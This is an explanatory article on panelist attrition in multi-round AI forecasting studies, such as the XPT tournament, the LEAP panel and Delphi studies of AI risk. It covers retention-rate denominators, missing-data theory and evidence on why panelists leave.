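# Panelist Dropout in Multi-Round AI Forecasting Studies

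## Rounds, panels and the ways people leave them

Panelist dropout, or attrition, is the loss of people who answer at least one round of a study and then stop. It can affect any study that questions the same group more than once, which includes much of the forecasting about artificial intelligence. A researcher might ask AI experts or practised forecasters to estimate the year in which AI will match human professionals, then ask them for new estimates weeks or months later. Some do not reply. If those who drop out think differently from those who stay, the final estimates describe a different group from the one the researcher recruited, and the results can change even though nobody has changed their mind.

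Researchers run several rounds, despite the added expense and the risk of dropout, to learn how forecasts change, either when people hear each other's arguments or as events unfold. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, compared tracking forecasts as events unfold to tracking inflation expectations, which the Survey of Professional Forecasters has done since the 1960s by regularly asking economic forecasters about inflation and growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the AI field, adds that returning to the same panel may help to separate genuine updating from noise.

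Repeating a survey with new respondents can't show whether people changed their minds. If AI researchers in 2026 give earlier dates than AI researchers gave in 2023, opinion in the field may have shifted, or a different part of the field may have answered. A panel questions the same people each time, so it can show whether their views changed, but only for members who keep responding.

### Three designs

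The Delphi study is the oldest of the designs in use. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it during the Cold War to question military experts about a possible Soviet attack. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023) lists four features: the panelists do not know who else is on the panel, they answer repeatedly, they see a controlled summary of the others' answers, and the researcher combines the answers statistically.

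The first round often consists of open questions, from which the researcher draws up a list of statements or quantities to estimate. In the next round, each panelist responds to the list independently. The researcher then sends back a summary of the group's median, spread and reasons, and each panelist either keeps or revises their earlier answer. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three, or when answers stop moving. A two-round study can take two to six months, according to Shang. Panels are also small, most often between 8 and 20 people, so one departure from a panel of ten removes a tenth of the answers. Because each summary covers only the people who answered that round, later summaries omit the views of anyone who has left.

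Most Delphi studies aim for agreement, though a variant called the policy Delphi maps disagreement instead. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, point out that the final consensus comes only from panelists who complete every round.

A staged tournament lets the forecasters argue with each other directly. The main example in AI forecasting is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. The rest were superforecasters, people who had made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. One purpose was to test whether people with opposing views could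 persuade each other.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger described four stages of the tournament. Forecasters first worked alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then revised their forecasts in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to respond to each other's arguments, and the forecasters updated again. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could make further updates. At every stage, forecasters wrote out their reasons as well as their numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months, neither group had materially moved the other. A result like this depends on comparing early forecasts with late ones, so it matters who was still forecasting at the end. When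 members drop out, their teams also lose arguments that the remaining members would otherwise have had to answer.

A standing panel has no planned last round. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute has run since June 2025, sends a survey roughly once a month to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions and should take an expert 30 to 40 minutes, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Most waves cover a new subject, such as AI in scientific discovery in the second and adoption and social effects in the third. The organisers occasionally repeat an old question. They first did so in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when panelists again forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters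 Update Their AI Timelines* compares the two sets of forecasts using a matched comparison, restricted to the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves.

After dropout, the people answering a later round may no longer resemble the original panel. If a question is repeated from an earlier round, dropout can also distort the apparent change in the answers.

### Ways of not answering

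Some answers are missing because people never joined the panel, rather than because they dropped out. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, by Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, uses "nonresponse" for the failure to recruit eligible people and "attrition" for the loss of people who have enrolled and taken part. Nonresponse is often much larger. LEAP's organisers listed 773 economists as potential panelists and had received at least one completed survey from 66 of them by the end of the third wave. Later rounds cannot fill such a gap, and even perfect retention does not show that it is harmless.

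Some participants leave for good and others miss a round and come back, but the two groups look identical when the round closes. Wagner and colleagues note that studies define dropout differently. Some count a person as having left only after formally withdrawing, and others after missing a set number of waves. The rule can be quite lenient. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* asks members of a standing panel to complete at least 80% of the surveys in each six months, so a member who misses one survey in ten is in good standing. A three-round Delphi study leaves little time to return, so a panelist who misses a round has usually left for good. On a monthly panel, some of the people absent from the latest wave will return, so that wave always makes dropout look somewhat worse than it will turn out to be.

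The cause of an absence is often just as unclear. Wagner and colleagues distinguish between failures to locate a person, failures to make contact, and refusals. An AI researcher who leaves a university for a company may lose the email address that receives the invitations. The organiser sees the same silence from someone who has decided that the study is a waste of time, but the two absences may affect the results very differently.

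Panelists can also answer a round but leave some questions blank, which the study's design may allow. In the XPT, every forecaster had to answer the questions about existential risk, but the organisers assigned each person only a random subset of the shorter-range questions and left the others optional. A blank therefore counts as a skipped question only if the question was assigned. If the people who skip a question about AI are those who feel least sure about AI, the answers come from a narrower group than the number of participants in the round suggests.

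Declining effort is the hardest form of dropout to see. The panelist still responds in every round but writes shorter reasons, stops joining the discussion, or repeats an old forecast without reconsidering it. An unchanged forecast may come from someone who considered the opposing arguments and rejected them, or from someone who never read them. Organisers make this problem worse when they carry forward the old forecasts of panelists who have stopped responding, because people who left are then recorded as having kept their views.

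Surveys can partly check whether respondents are paying attention. LEAP's survey software records how long a panelist is active on the page. In a 2024 survey of the American public about AI, Pew Research Center checked for respondents who left questions blank at very high rates or always picked the first or last option, and it removed five people.

### What to divide by

A "retention rate" is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. In a hypothetical panel on AI timelines, the organisers invite 200 people, 120 enrol, and 100 answer round 1. Of those 100, 75 answer round 2. Round 3 is answered by 66 people, of whom 60 answered both earlier rounds and 6 answered round 1 but missed round 2.

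| Denominator | People in it | Of these, answered round 3 | "Retention rate" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invited | 200 | 66 | 33% |
| Enrolled | 120 | 66 | 55% |
| Answered round 1 | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| Answered round 2 (the previous round) | 75 | 60 | 80% |

All four rates are correct. An organiser could also get 88% by mistakenly dividing the 66 answers in round 3 by the 75 in round 2, but 6 of those 66 people did not take part in round 2. Completers, the people who answered every round, were 60 of the 100 who started, a lower share than the third row suggests.

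Dropout in the strict sense should be calculated as a share of the people who answered round 1, since nobody can drop out of a study they never took part in. The rate among people invited bears on how well the panel represents the field. The rate among those enrolled mixes the two, because it includes people who signed up but never answered. The rate among the previous round's respondents helps identify when a study lost people, but it can make dropout in a long study look small. If 95% of each round's respondents answer the next round and nobody who leaves returns, only about 57% of the original respondents remain in the twelfth round (0.95 to the eleventh power).

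The gap can be far wider in real surveys. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 5,410 of the 5,961 panel members sampled answered the public survey, a response rate of 91%. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who never joined the panel or had since left it, was 3%.

Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as a panel of 339 experts, counting everyone who completed at least one of the first three waves. This cumulative count doesn't fall when someone leaves, so it doesn't measure retention. Shang reports attrition rates from 0% to 92% for classical Delphi studies, but the range is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator each study used.

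### Three classes of missing answers

The effect of dropout depends on both how many panelists leave and how leaving relates to the forecasts they would have given. Losing a tenth of the panel can therefore distort a study's average more than losing half. *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* sets out the standard classification of missing data, which comes from the statistician Donald Rubin.

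Answers are missing completely at random when the people who did not answer are a random subset of the panel. Suppose a mail server fails and a random tenth of the panelists never receive the round 3 invitation. Their absence is unrelated to their views on AI, so the remaining nine-tenths should differ from the full panel only by chance.

The next class, missing at random, has a misleading name. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain that the missing and observed values may differ systematically, so long as other recorded information entirely explains the difference. Suppose economists leave an AI panel more often than computer scientists do, and also expect slower progress. The leavers would then have given lower forecasts than the stayers overall. But if leavers and stayers within each field would have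 answered much alike, the answers are missing at random given the panelist's field. Panels have an advantage over single surveys here because they record each person's earlier forecasts. If people with very high round 1 forecasts quit more often, the later answers can still be missing at random, provided that leavers and stayers with the same recorded history would have given similar answers in later rounds.

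Answers are missing not at random when leaving depends on the unrecorded answer itself, even among people whose recorded data are the same. For example, two computer scientists might both give a 30% chance of some AI milestone by 2030 in round 2. After a new model comes out, one keeps the same forecast and stays in the panel. The other privately moves to 70%, decides that filling in surveys is no longer a good use of time, and stops. The organisers have identical records for the two up to that point, and they never receive the 70% forecast that would distinguish them.

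An example shows how each class affects an average. Suppose a panel has 50 economists, who would all forecast 20% in the last round, and 50 computer scientists, half of whom would forecast 30% and half 50%. The full panel's mean would be 30%.

If 60 people remain and the losses are completely random, the expected mean is still 30%. Now suppose that 20 economists and 40 computer scientists remain, and that the losses are random within each field. The completers' mean rises to about 33%, though nobody has changed their forecast. Because the organisers know everyone's field, they can correct this by giving the two fields equal weight again, which brings the expected mean back to 30%. Now suppose that the same numbers remain, but that all 10 of the missing computer scientists would have said 50%. The completers' mean is about 32%, and equal weighting lowers it to just under 29%. The adjustment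 overshoots, and the organisers cannot tell from their records, which don't show that the missing computer scientists differed from those who stayed.

Without adjustment, the completers' average is guaranteed to be an unbiased estimate for the original panel only if dropout is completely random. It can still be unbiased otherwise, for example if economists leave more often than computer scientists but make the same forecasts. Whatever the reason for dropout, it makes the average less precise, because 60 answers carry more random error than 100.

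The rule holds for simple summaries such as means and medians, which most AI forecasting studies publish, but it is too strict for some other analyses. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) shows that most regression models give unbiased results from complete cases when the chance of being complete does not depend on the outcome, after accounting for the other variables in the model. In the example where losses were random within each field, a researcher could therefore use the completers to estimate the difference between economists' and computer scientists' forecasts without bias, even though the completers' overall average was wrong.

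## How many panelists have left AI forecasting exercises

In AI forecasting exercises with usable published counts, between about a fifth and a half of the people who started did not take part in every round. The lowest dropout rates were 19%, among the superforecasters in the XPT, and 21%, among the experts in a 2025 Delphi study of AI risks. The highest was 51%, among the XPT's experts. Some of this variation is because the exercises differ in length and workload, and their organisers count completion differently.

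### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT demanded far more of its panelists than an ordinary survey does. McCluskey (2023), one of its superforecasters, recalled in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that there were 59 questions. The organisers asked each forecaster to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. Another participant reported that a first forecast on one pandemic question took about 90 minutes. At that pace, 15 questions would take more than 22 hours before any discussion began, though few people can have spent that long on every question.

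The organisers selected the experts from several hundred applicants. They chose 32 specialists in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 people who study long-run risks in general. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams gives the starting numbers as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some accounts swap the two.)

The dropout figures in circulation come from a footnote in the organisers' report, as quoted by readers. According to the footnote, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, so 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts did not. Surveys before and after the tournament fit these figures well. All 89 superforecasters completed the first survey and 73 completed the second, while the number of respondents classed as biorisk experts fell from 14 to 7.

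Superforecasters dropped out of the tournament at a lower rate than other participants. They were 53% of the people who started and 65% of those who completed every stage, so experts in the last stage were debating in a group with a higher share of superforecasters than the organisers had recruited.

Neither total shows when people left. Someone who skipped the second stage and came back for the rest would also not count as completing all four, so some of the 41 experts counted as missing may have been present at the end.

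McCluskey counts 88 superforecasters and 71 experts who answered the compulsory question about human extinction from AI. Only 39 experts completed all four stages, so at least 32 of those 71 missed some part of the tournament. Some of their forecasts may date from the first stage, before they had seen anyone else's arguments. The experts' median on AI extinction therefore probably includes forecasts from many more people than were still debating the question in October.

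Very few experts answered some optional questions. Of the 40 people who forecast the largest amount of computing power that would go into an AI experiment, 33 were superforecasters and only seven were experts, two in AI and five in other fields. Dropout only partly explains this, because most forecasters were free to skip the question. McCluskey suspected that the superforecasters, by persisting more, put mild peer pressure on the AI specialists. This is a guess, but a reasonable one given these ratios.

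### Panelists who stayed but did less

Several XPT participants have written online that their own effort, or their team's, declined during the tournament. McCluskey wrote that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but that discussion reached "drastically diminishing returns" after a couple of weeks. Towards the end, teams spent a fair amount of time summarising their arguments and reading other teams' summaries, from which he learned almost nothing. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over the 59 questions, and he found the website awkward because forecasters had to work through many pages to find new comments.

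Another participant lost motivation because everything took longer than expected. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this person had forgotten the details of the question. The team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and no sense of connection developed. Someone in another group estimated that only about a third of its members joined the discussion.

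One participant's account shows how declining effort can lead to dropout. This participant put a lot of thought into the first forecasts, then lost interest in the next stage when nobody on the team got a discussion going. The participant also found it tedious to repeat the same general scepticism about existential risk for question after question. After contributing a little to the second stage, the participant asked to withdraw, and an organiser quickly agreed. A table of participants would list this as one departure in stage 2, without showing that the lack of team discussion had contributed to it.

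Karger and colleagues found that neither group materially moved the other, but this was a weaker test of persuasion if the decline meant that people were making less effort by the time the groups met. According to one participant, people had already been working for months by then, and the rules no longer required forum posts, as they had in the first team stage. The same participant thought other causes of the stalemate were more important, though, including biases on both sides and strong loyalty to the original teams.

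Not everyone saw a decline. One participant remembered that the best discussions came in the later stages. An expert who commented on McCluskey's account recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their risk estimates by offering considerations they hadn't thought of and clearing up misreadings of the questions.

These recollections come from a handful of people who chose to write about the tournament, so they can't show how common low effort was. But they are a reason not to assume that all 111 people who completed every stage engaged fully throughout. Counts of posts and revised forecasts in each stage would be much better evidence.

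The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later, narrower exercise with just 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. An XPT participant who also joined a follow-up on AI thought the follow-up's organisers had put much more effort into helping the two camps explore their disagreements.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

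LEAP spreads its work over many short surveys. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, slightly more than the 30 to 40 minutes stated in the invitation. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29. The true times are probably higher, because the timer stopped whenever a panelist left the page, even to look something up. For comparison, Pew Research Center aims for 10 to 15 minutes per survey on its main American panel.

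The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, but by only 4% from the second to the third. An early drop like this would be expected if some people join out of curiosity and stop once they discover how long the survey takes. The change of subject from AI progress in general to AI in scientific discovery may also have contributed, since some panelists may have felt they had little to offer in the second wave. If that were the main reason, many of them should have returned for the third wave, when the subject changed again, but total completions did not recover.

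Murphy and colleagues also give the falls from the second wave to the third for each group:

| Group | Fall in completions, wave 2 to wave 3 | People who completed at least one of the first three waves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Economists | 1.7% | 68 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5% | 60 |
| Members of the public | 3.8% | about 1,400 |
| Computer scientists | 4.7% | 76 |
| AI industry employees | 5.3% | 76 |
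| AI policy experts | 7.2% | 119 |

The groups are too small for the difference in dropout between policy experts and economists to mean much. The fall among policy experts was 7.2%, about four times the 1.7% among economists, but that is at most eight or nine policy experts. With at most 68 economists answering, their fall can only be one person. The four expert groups' falls average nearer to 5% than to the 4% reported for all experts, a gap of only two or three people. The larger loss, between the first two waves, would be a better place to look for differences between professions.

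Time spent on the surveys does not explain these falls in completions either, since superforecasters spent three times as long as members of the public and their completions fell by about the same percentage. In the XPT, too, superforecasters were much more likely than experts to stay. Superforecasters forecast as a hobby and have already stuck with it through earlier tournaments, whereas AI researchers have to fit it around their work.

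### Why a small fall can hide large losses

LEAP's 4% is a net figure. It compares the number of surveys completed in the second and third waves, without checking whether the same people completed them. Some panelists will have answered only one of the two, and those who returned or joined in the third wave offset those who left.

If 250 experts complete one wave and 240 complete the next, the net fall is 4%. Either 10 people left and nobody replaced them, or more left and others took their place. For example, 50 could have left and 40 others joined. In the second case, a fifth of the earlier respondents are missing, and the two waves' medians come from groups with only 200 members in common.

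The published LEAP figures set a minimum on how many of the 339 experts were missing from the third wave, though they don't show the gross losses from wave to wave. Even if all 339 had answered the first wave, falls of 23% and then 4% would leave about 250. So roughly a quarter or more of the experts whom the organisers count as panelists did not complete the third wave. If only 300 had answered the first wave, about 222 would have answered the third, and about 35% of the 339 would have been missing.

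Net and gross losses differed widely in one small European study. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round policy Delphi on European AI governance, run in mid-2024. The team invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and European Union institutions. The first questionnaire had 18 items, many with space for written reasons, and the second had 12.

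| Expert category | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policymakers | 5 | 5 |
| Academics | 8 | 6 |
| NGOs and think tanks | 7 | 7 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

The panel shrank from 22 to 19, a net loss of 14%, but only 12 of the 19 had answered the first round. Ten of the original 22 had left, a gross loss of 45%, and seven new people had joined. The category counts look stable because newcomers from the same categories offset seven of the ten departures. Each round had five policymakers, for example, but the table doesn't show whether they were the same five.

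Ojanen and colleagues give the returning share as 63%, meaning that 12 of the 19 people in the second round had also taken part in the first. The first round had 22 people, so the retention rate was 55% (12 of 22).

The researchers admitted new experts to widen the range of views, and did not ask anyone to revise first-round answers in the second round. Turnover therefore does less harm here than in a study of whether experts changed their minds. The researchers could count the returning experts only because they tracked who had responded. If the questionnaires had been completely anonymous, the fall from 22 to 19 would have been the only visible sign of dropout.

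The best available indication of retention in LEAP's 2026 waves is a matched comparison of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the eighth wave and an earlier one. The first three waves drew 399 people (339 experts and 60 superforecasters), so about 66% of the early panel was still answering, or had resumed answering, in the eighth wave. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the comparison leaves out anyone who answered the eighth wave but missed the earlier one. Some of the 264 may have skipped waves in between.

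### A three-round Delphi study of AI risks

In the largest Delphi study in this group, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds and 58 did not.

Experts had to give 38 numbers for each risk they rated, in addition to any written reasons. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. They then rated how vulnerable seven kinds of organisation or person were to the risk, how responsible the same seven were for addressing it, and how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were. Saeri and colleagues limited the burden by asking people to rate only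 the risks they knew about. They considered dividing the risks more finely but judged that this would be too much work for the panel over three rounds.

The second- and third-round surveys came with each panelist's earlier answers filled in. Panelists saw histograms of the group's ratings and other people's reasons, and could then change their own answers or leave them alone. The prefilled answers must have made the later rounds much quicker to complete, but they also make the 79% harder to interpret, because a panelist could complete the third round without reconsidering anything. The figure measures how many people returned and submitted the survey. Estimating how many reconsidered their answers would require data on how many changed a rating, added a reason, or at least spent some time on the page.

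Losses may also have been uneven between risks, which the overall rate would not show. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. If a fifth of them left, the risk with the fewest raters would lose about seven people and the one with the most would lose about 33. Losing seven of 34 raters could shift the average a good deal if those seven held similar views.

### The figures side by side

The table below gives the denominator for each rate. "Gross" means the organisers tracked individual panelists, and "net" means they compared the number of answers in two waves.

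| Exercise and group | Denominator | Numerator | Kept | Lost | Type |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| XPT, superforecasters | 89 who began | 72 who completed all four stages | 81% | 19% | Gross |
| XPT, experts | 80 who began | 39 who completed all four stages | 49% | 51% | Gross |
| XPT, everyone | 169 who began | 111 who completed all four stages | 66% | 34% | Gross |
| LEAP, experts | Completions in wave 1 | Completions in wave 2 | 77% | 23% | Net |
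| LEAP, experts | Completions in wave 2 | Completions in wave 3 | 96% | 4% | Net |
| LEAP, experts and superforecasters | 399 who completed at least one of waves 1–3 | 264 who completed wave 8 and an earlier wave with the same question | At least 66% | At most 34% | Gross |
| Saeri and colleagues, experts | 272 who took part | 214 who completed all three rounds | 79% | 21% | Gross |
| Ojanen and colleagues, experts | 22 who answered round 1 | 12 who also answered round 2 | 55% | 45% | Gross |

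Exercises with more rounds have more chances to lose people. If the dropout rate in the XPT had been constant across its four stages, about 79% of the remaining experts and about 93% of the remaining superforecasters would have continued from each stage to the next. The corresponding figure for Saeri and colleagues is 89%. The European study kept 55% over its single transition, the lowest retention by this measure, although the XPT's experts had the largest total loss. These averages should not be taken literally, since losses can be uneven. In LEAP's first three waves, nearly all of the net loss came between the first and second waves.

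Exercises that required more work did not always lose more panelists. The European study used two questionnaires and lost nearly half its panel, whereas Saeri and colleagues used three long ones and lost a fifth. Saeri and colleagues' panelists had stronger reasons to return, including authorship for many of them, and pre-filled answers reduced the work in later rounds. The European researchers did not need to keep the same people. There are too few exercises, with too many differences between them, to isolate the effect of workload.

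There is also little sign that exercises keep more of their panelists when a smaller share of invitees join. The European study got first-round answers from 11% of the people it invited, then lost 45% of those respondents. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, 20% of which led to a completed survey, and they lost a much smaller share of their panel. LEAP's organisers listed about 4,000 experts in four fields, and 280 of them, or 7%, completed at least one of the first three surveys. In all three cases, non-response at entry far exceeded dropout.

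### Benchmarks from other fields

Published dropout rates for other kinds of panel don't give a clear standard. Shang's range for classical Delphi studies, 0% to 92%, is so wide that almost any result would fall within it. A loss of 21% over three rounds is nearer the low end of that range, and the 51% loss among the XPT's experts is slightly above its midpoint.

Large public opinion panels do better from one survey to the next. In Pew's AI survey, 91% of the panel members sampled responded, though the survey was much shorter. Pew's figure also covers only one occasion, so it is more comparable to LEAP's wave-to-wave change than to the share who completed a whole Delphi study. If a panel got 91% each time, with members missing at random, only about 75% would answer three surveys in a row, so Saeri and colleagues' 79% looks respectable.

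Standing panels of academics may be a fairer comparison for LEAP. The Social Science Prediction Platform's 80% participation rule is a condition of membership rather than a measured result, but it suggests what level of participation organisers in a neighbouring field consider acceptable. If every member only just met it, a fifth of the panel would miss a typical survey, even though nobody had left.

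Forecasting tournaments can lose people much faster. The organisers of a six-month Czech tournament reported that weekly active participants fell 75%, from about 160 to about 40. Weekly activity is a stricter measure than completing a stage, because someone who forecasts every two weeks counts as inactive half the time. Even so, the comparison makes the superforecasters' 19% dropout rate in the XPT look unusually low for months of evening work that felt unpaid, and the experts' 51% less surprising.

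No long record of dropout exists for panels of AI experts. Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of such experts. The only earlier repeated sample they found came from researchers who matched respondents in later surveys to their answers in an older one.

To finish with 50 experts who have answered every round, a new study would need to start with about 64 if it lost people at the same rate as Saeri and colleagues' Delphi, or about 103 if it lost them at the rate the XPT lost experts.

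## Whether those who leave differ from those who stay

There is little direct evidence that panelists with minority opinions are more likely than others to drop out, though writers on the Delphi method often warn that they are. Three studies from medicine and mental health compared leavers' earlier answers with stayers' and found no difference, but two were too small to detect anything except a large difference. There is better evidence that some groups leave more often than others, and that many people leave because they lack time or interest.

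### The claim about minority opinions

An influential version of the warning comes from Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*. They reviewed 15 Delphi studies on core outcome sets, which are agreed lists of the results that clinical trials of a given condition should measure. They wrote that people with minority opinions "may be more likely to drop out", which would make the final agreement look stronger than it was. They gave no data or citation for this.

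The 15 studies probably could not have shown whether panelists who left differed from those who stayed. Only 11 reported how many first-round respondents also completed the last round, and none published the results for every outcome in every round. Sinha and colleagues drafted a paragraph for organisers to send to panelists, asking them not to leave just because they feel the rest of the group disagrees with them. Sending it takes almost no effort, so the advice is reasonable even if the claim behind it is wrong.

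Later papers repeat the claim with varying certainty. Gargon, Crew and colleagues wrote in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates* that dropout "could mean" that people with minority opinions leave. Williamson co-wrote both this paper and the earlier paper, so this is not independent support. Belton, Wright and colleagues state more firmly in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that where dropout is high, people with dissenting views "are more likely to drop-out", citing a 2019 article by Humphrey-Murto and de Wit. But Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* and concluded that the reasons for dropping out remain unclear.

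Rowe and Wright (2001), writing about Delphi panels in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, cited a 1984 paper by Bardecki for the observation that panelists tend to drop out after each round. They reasoned that the group's forecasts should become more accurate if the worst panelists left, but that those who left might instead be the busiest or the most impatient. They called this an empirical question that needed an answer.

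### Comparing leavers' earlier answers with stayers'

The most direct test compares the round 1 answers of panelists who later left with those of panelists who stayed.

The largest of the three comparisons is in *Development of a standardised set of metrics for monitoring site performance*. Its panelists, most of whom managed clinical trials, rated possible measures of how well each hospital or clinic was running its part of a trial. Of the 277 people who completed round 1 in 2017, 211 completed round 3. The researchers found no evidence that those who left had scored the measures differently from those who stayed. People in different kinds of job also dropped out at roughly the same rate.

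Dropout was higher in *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*. Only 38 of its 74 first-round panelists completed round 2, but their round 1 ratings did not differ significantly from those of the panelists who left. In *Specialty Training's Organizational Readiness for curriculum Change (STORC)*, 41 panelists rated the relevance of each item in a questionnaire about changing how hospitals train specialists. The 7 who did not answer the second round had given similar ratings to the 34 who did.

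| Panel | Stayed | Left | Difference found | Smallest difference the study would usually detect |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Trial-site metrics | 211 | 66 | None | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Home-based treatment | 38 | 36 | None | 0.65 standard deviations |
| Specialist training | 34 | 7 | None | 1.2 standard deviations |

The last column, a rough calculation from the panel sizes, gives the gap between the two groups' average ratings that a study of that size would detect four times in five, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings are spread, were 1.5 points on a nine-point scale, the specialist training study would miss a one-point gap nearly two times in three.

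Researchers who compare ratings on many items usually set a stricter significance threshold, so that they don't mistake chance differences for real ones. The home-based treatment study used 0.001, which raises the smallest gap it could detect to nearly a full standard deviation. *Development of a gastroschisis core outcome set*, on a birth defect of the abdominal wall, used 0.002. Stricter thresholds also make it easier to conclude that dropout did no harm.

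Comparing averages is also a poor test of the claim about minorities. Suppose everyone who stays rates an item 6 out of 9, while half of the leavers rate it 3 and half rate it 9. Both groups average 6, though every leaver was in a minority. This problem may matter less in studies where nearly everyone rates the items highly, because dissenters will mostly be on the low side. It matters a great deal in AI forecasting, where a panel may include one minority that expects drastic change within a few years and another that expects little change for decades. Comparing how far leavers and stayers were from the group's median would be a better test.

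Some studies compare only the backgrounds of leavers and stayers. *Perceptions of mental health stigma toward diagnostic labels among health professionals* began with 48 participants and ended with 26. The researchers found no significant differences in sex, age or education between those who completed every round and those who withdrew. But people of the same age and education can disagree about which diagnostic labels are stigmatising, so the comparison does not test whether dissenters were more likely to leave.

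In very small panels, even comparing the views of those who left with the views of those who stayed would reveal little. *Toward an Occupational Justice–Informed Vocational Rehabilitation Framework for Mental Health Service Users*, a study in Namibia, went from 11 panelists to 8 and acknowledges that the views of those who left may have differed. With only three leavers, a difference would have to be very large to be distinguished from chance.

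### Lack of time

Panelists asked why they left usually cite lack of time. Niederberger and colleagues surveyed the participants in a three-round Delphi study from 2021 and 2022 on what to call childhood language disorders in German-speaking countries. *Definition and terminology of developmental language disorders* describes the study's demanding first questionnaire, which had eight blocks of questions, each with a summary of current research to read first. Of the 179 people who answered the survey, 156 had completed every round and 23 had dropped out. The dropouts most often cited lack of time.

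Those 23 are unusual because they abandoned one survey and then answered another about it. The follow-up had a response rate of 40%, and the roughly 270 people who did not reply probably include anyone who left because the study annoyed them.

Panelists who cite "lack of time" can also be saying politely that the study wasn't worth the time. In the German-language survey, completers rated the time commitment lower than dropouts did, even though completers had answered more questionnaires. They also found the questionnaire easier to use and paid more attention to the feedback. Whether panelists feel too busy may therefore depend partly on how useful or pleasant they find the study.

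Panelists in other surveys give similar reasons. In *Wildlife management and conservation in South Africa*, 25 experts described their experience of a policy Delphi. Those who had missed rounds mainly mentioned lack of time, how long each round took, missed deadlines and technical trouble. Yet 14 of the 25 thought three weeks was long enough to complete a round, so a longer deadline might not have kept many more of them in the panel.

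Organisers often never learn why panelists drop out. In the last round of *An Exploration of Factors Related to Dissemination*, a study of online health programmes, 59 of the 88 people invited responded. Three resigned for lack of time, and the organisers could not reach two others, who had left no contact details. Some of the rest mentioned lack of time or interest, but the organisers did not know why most of them had stopped.

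Response rates support the workload explanation, as well as what people report about themselves. Gargon and colleagues analysed 31 core outcome studies, containing 72 panels, and found that the response rate in the second round was 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten additional items on the questionnaire. The lists ranged from 8 to 148 items, which implies a difference of about 20 points between the shortest and the longest.

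Response rates were also lower in larger panels, by about 4 percentage points for every 50 additional members. Gargon and colleagues suggest that recruitment might explain this. Researchers contacted members of small panels directly but often recruited large panels through a charity or a website notice, and people may feel less committed to a study that never approached them personally. Both results are associations between studies, so they don't prove that cutting ten items from a questionnaire would keep another 1.4% of a panel. Studies with long lists may differ in other ways that affect dropout.

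### Lack of interest or confidence

In *What should be discussed when considering an induction of labour*, researchers asked parents and maternity professionals what information women should receive before deciding whether to have labour started artificially. Between the two rounds, 50% of the parents and 60% of the professionals dropped out. The researchers suggest that parents felt more strongly about the subject and that professionals had other demands on their time.

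About half of the professionals in round 1 were parents, compared with 65% in round 2. Given the 60% dropout rate, about 52% of the professionals with children stayed, compared with 28% of those without. Having children rarely gives people more free time, so personal interest seems a better explanation of this gap than workload.

People who feel less qualified may also be quicker to leave. In *A modified Delphi to inform development of a multidimensional diet quality score*, 17 of the 23 first-round panelists had expertise in food and nutrition policy, the most common specialism on the panel. Six of those 17 had left by round 3, compared with four of the other six. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with people outside the main specialism feeling they had less to offer.

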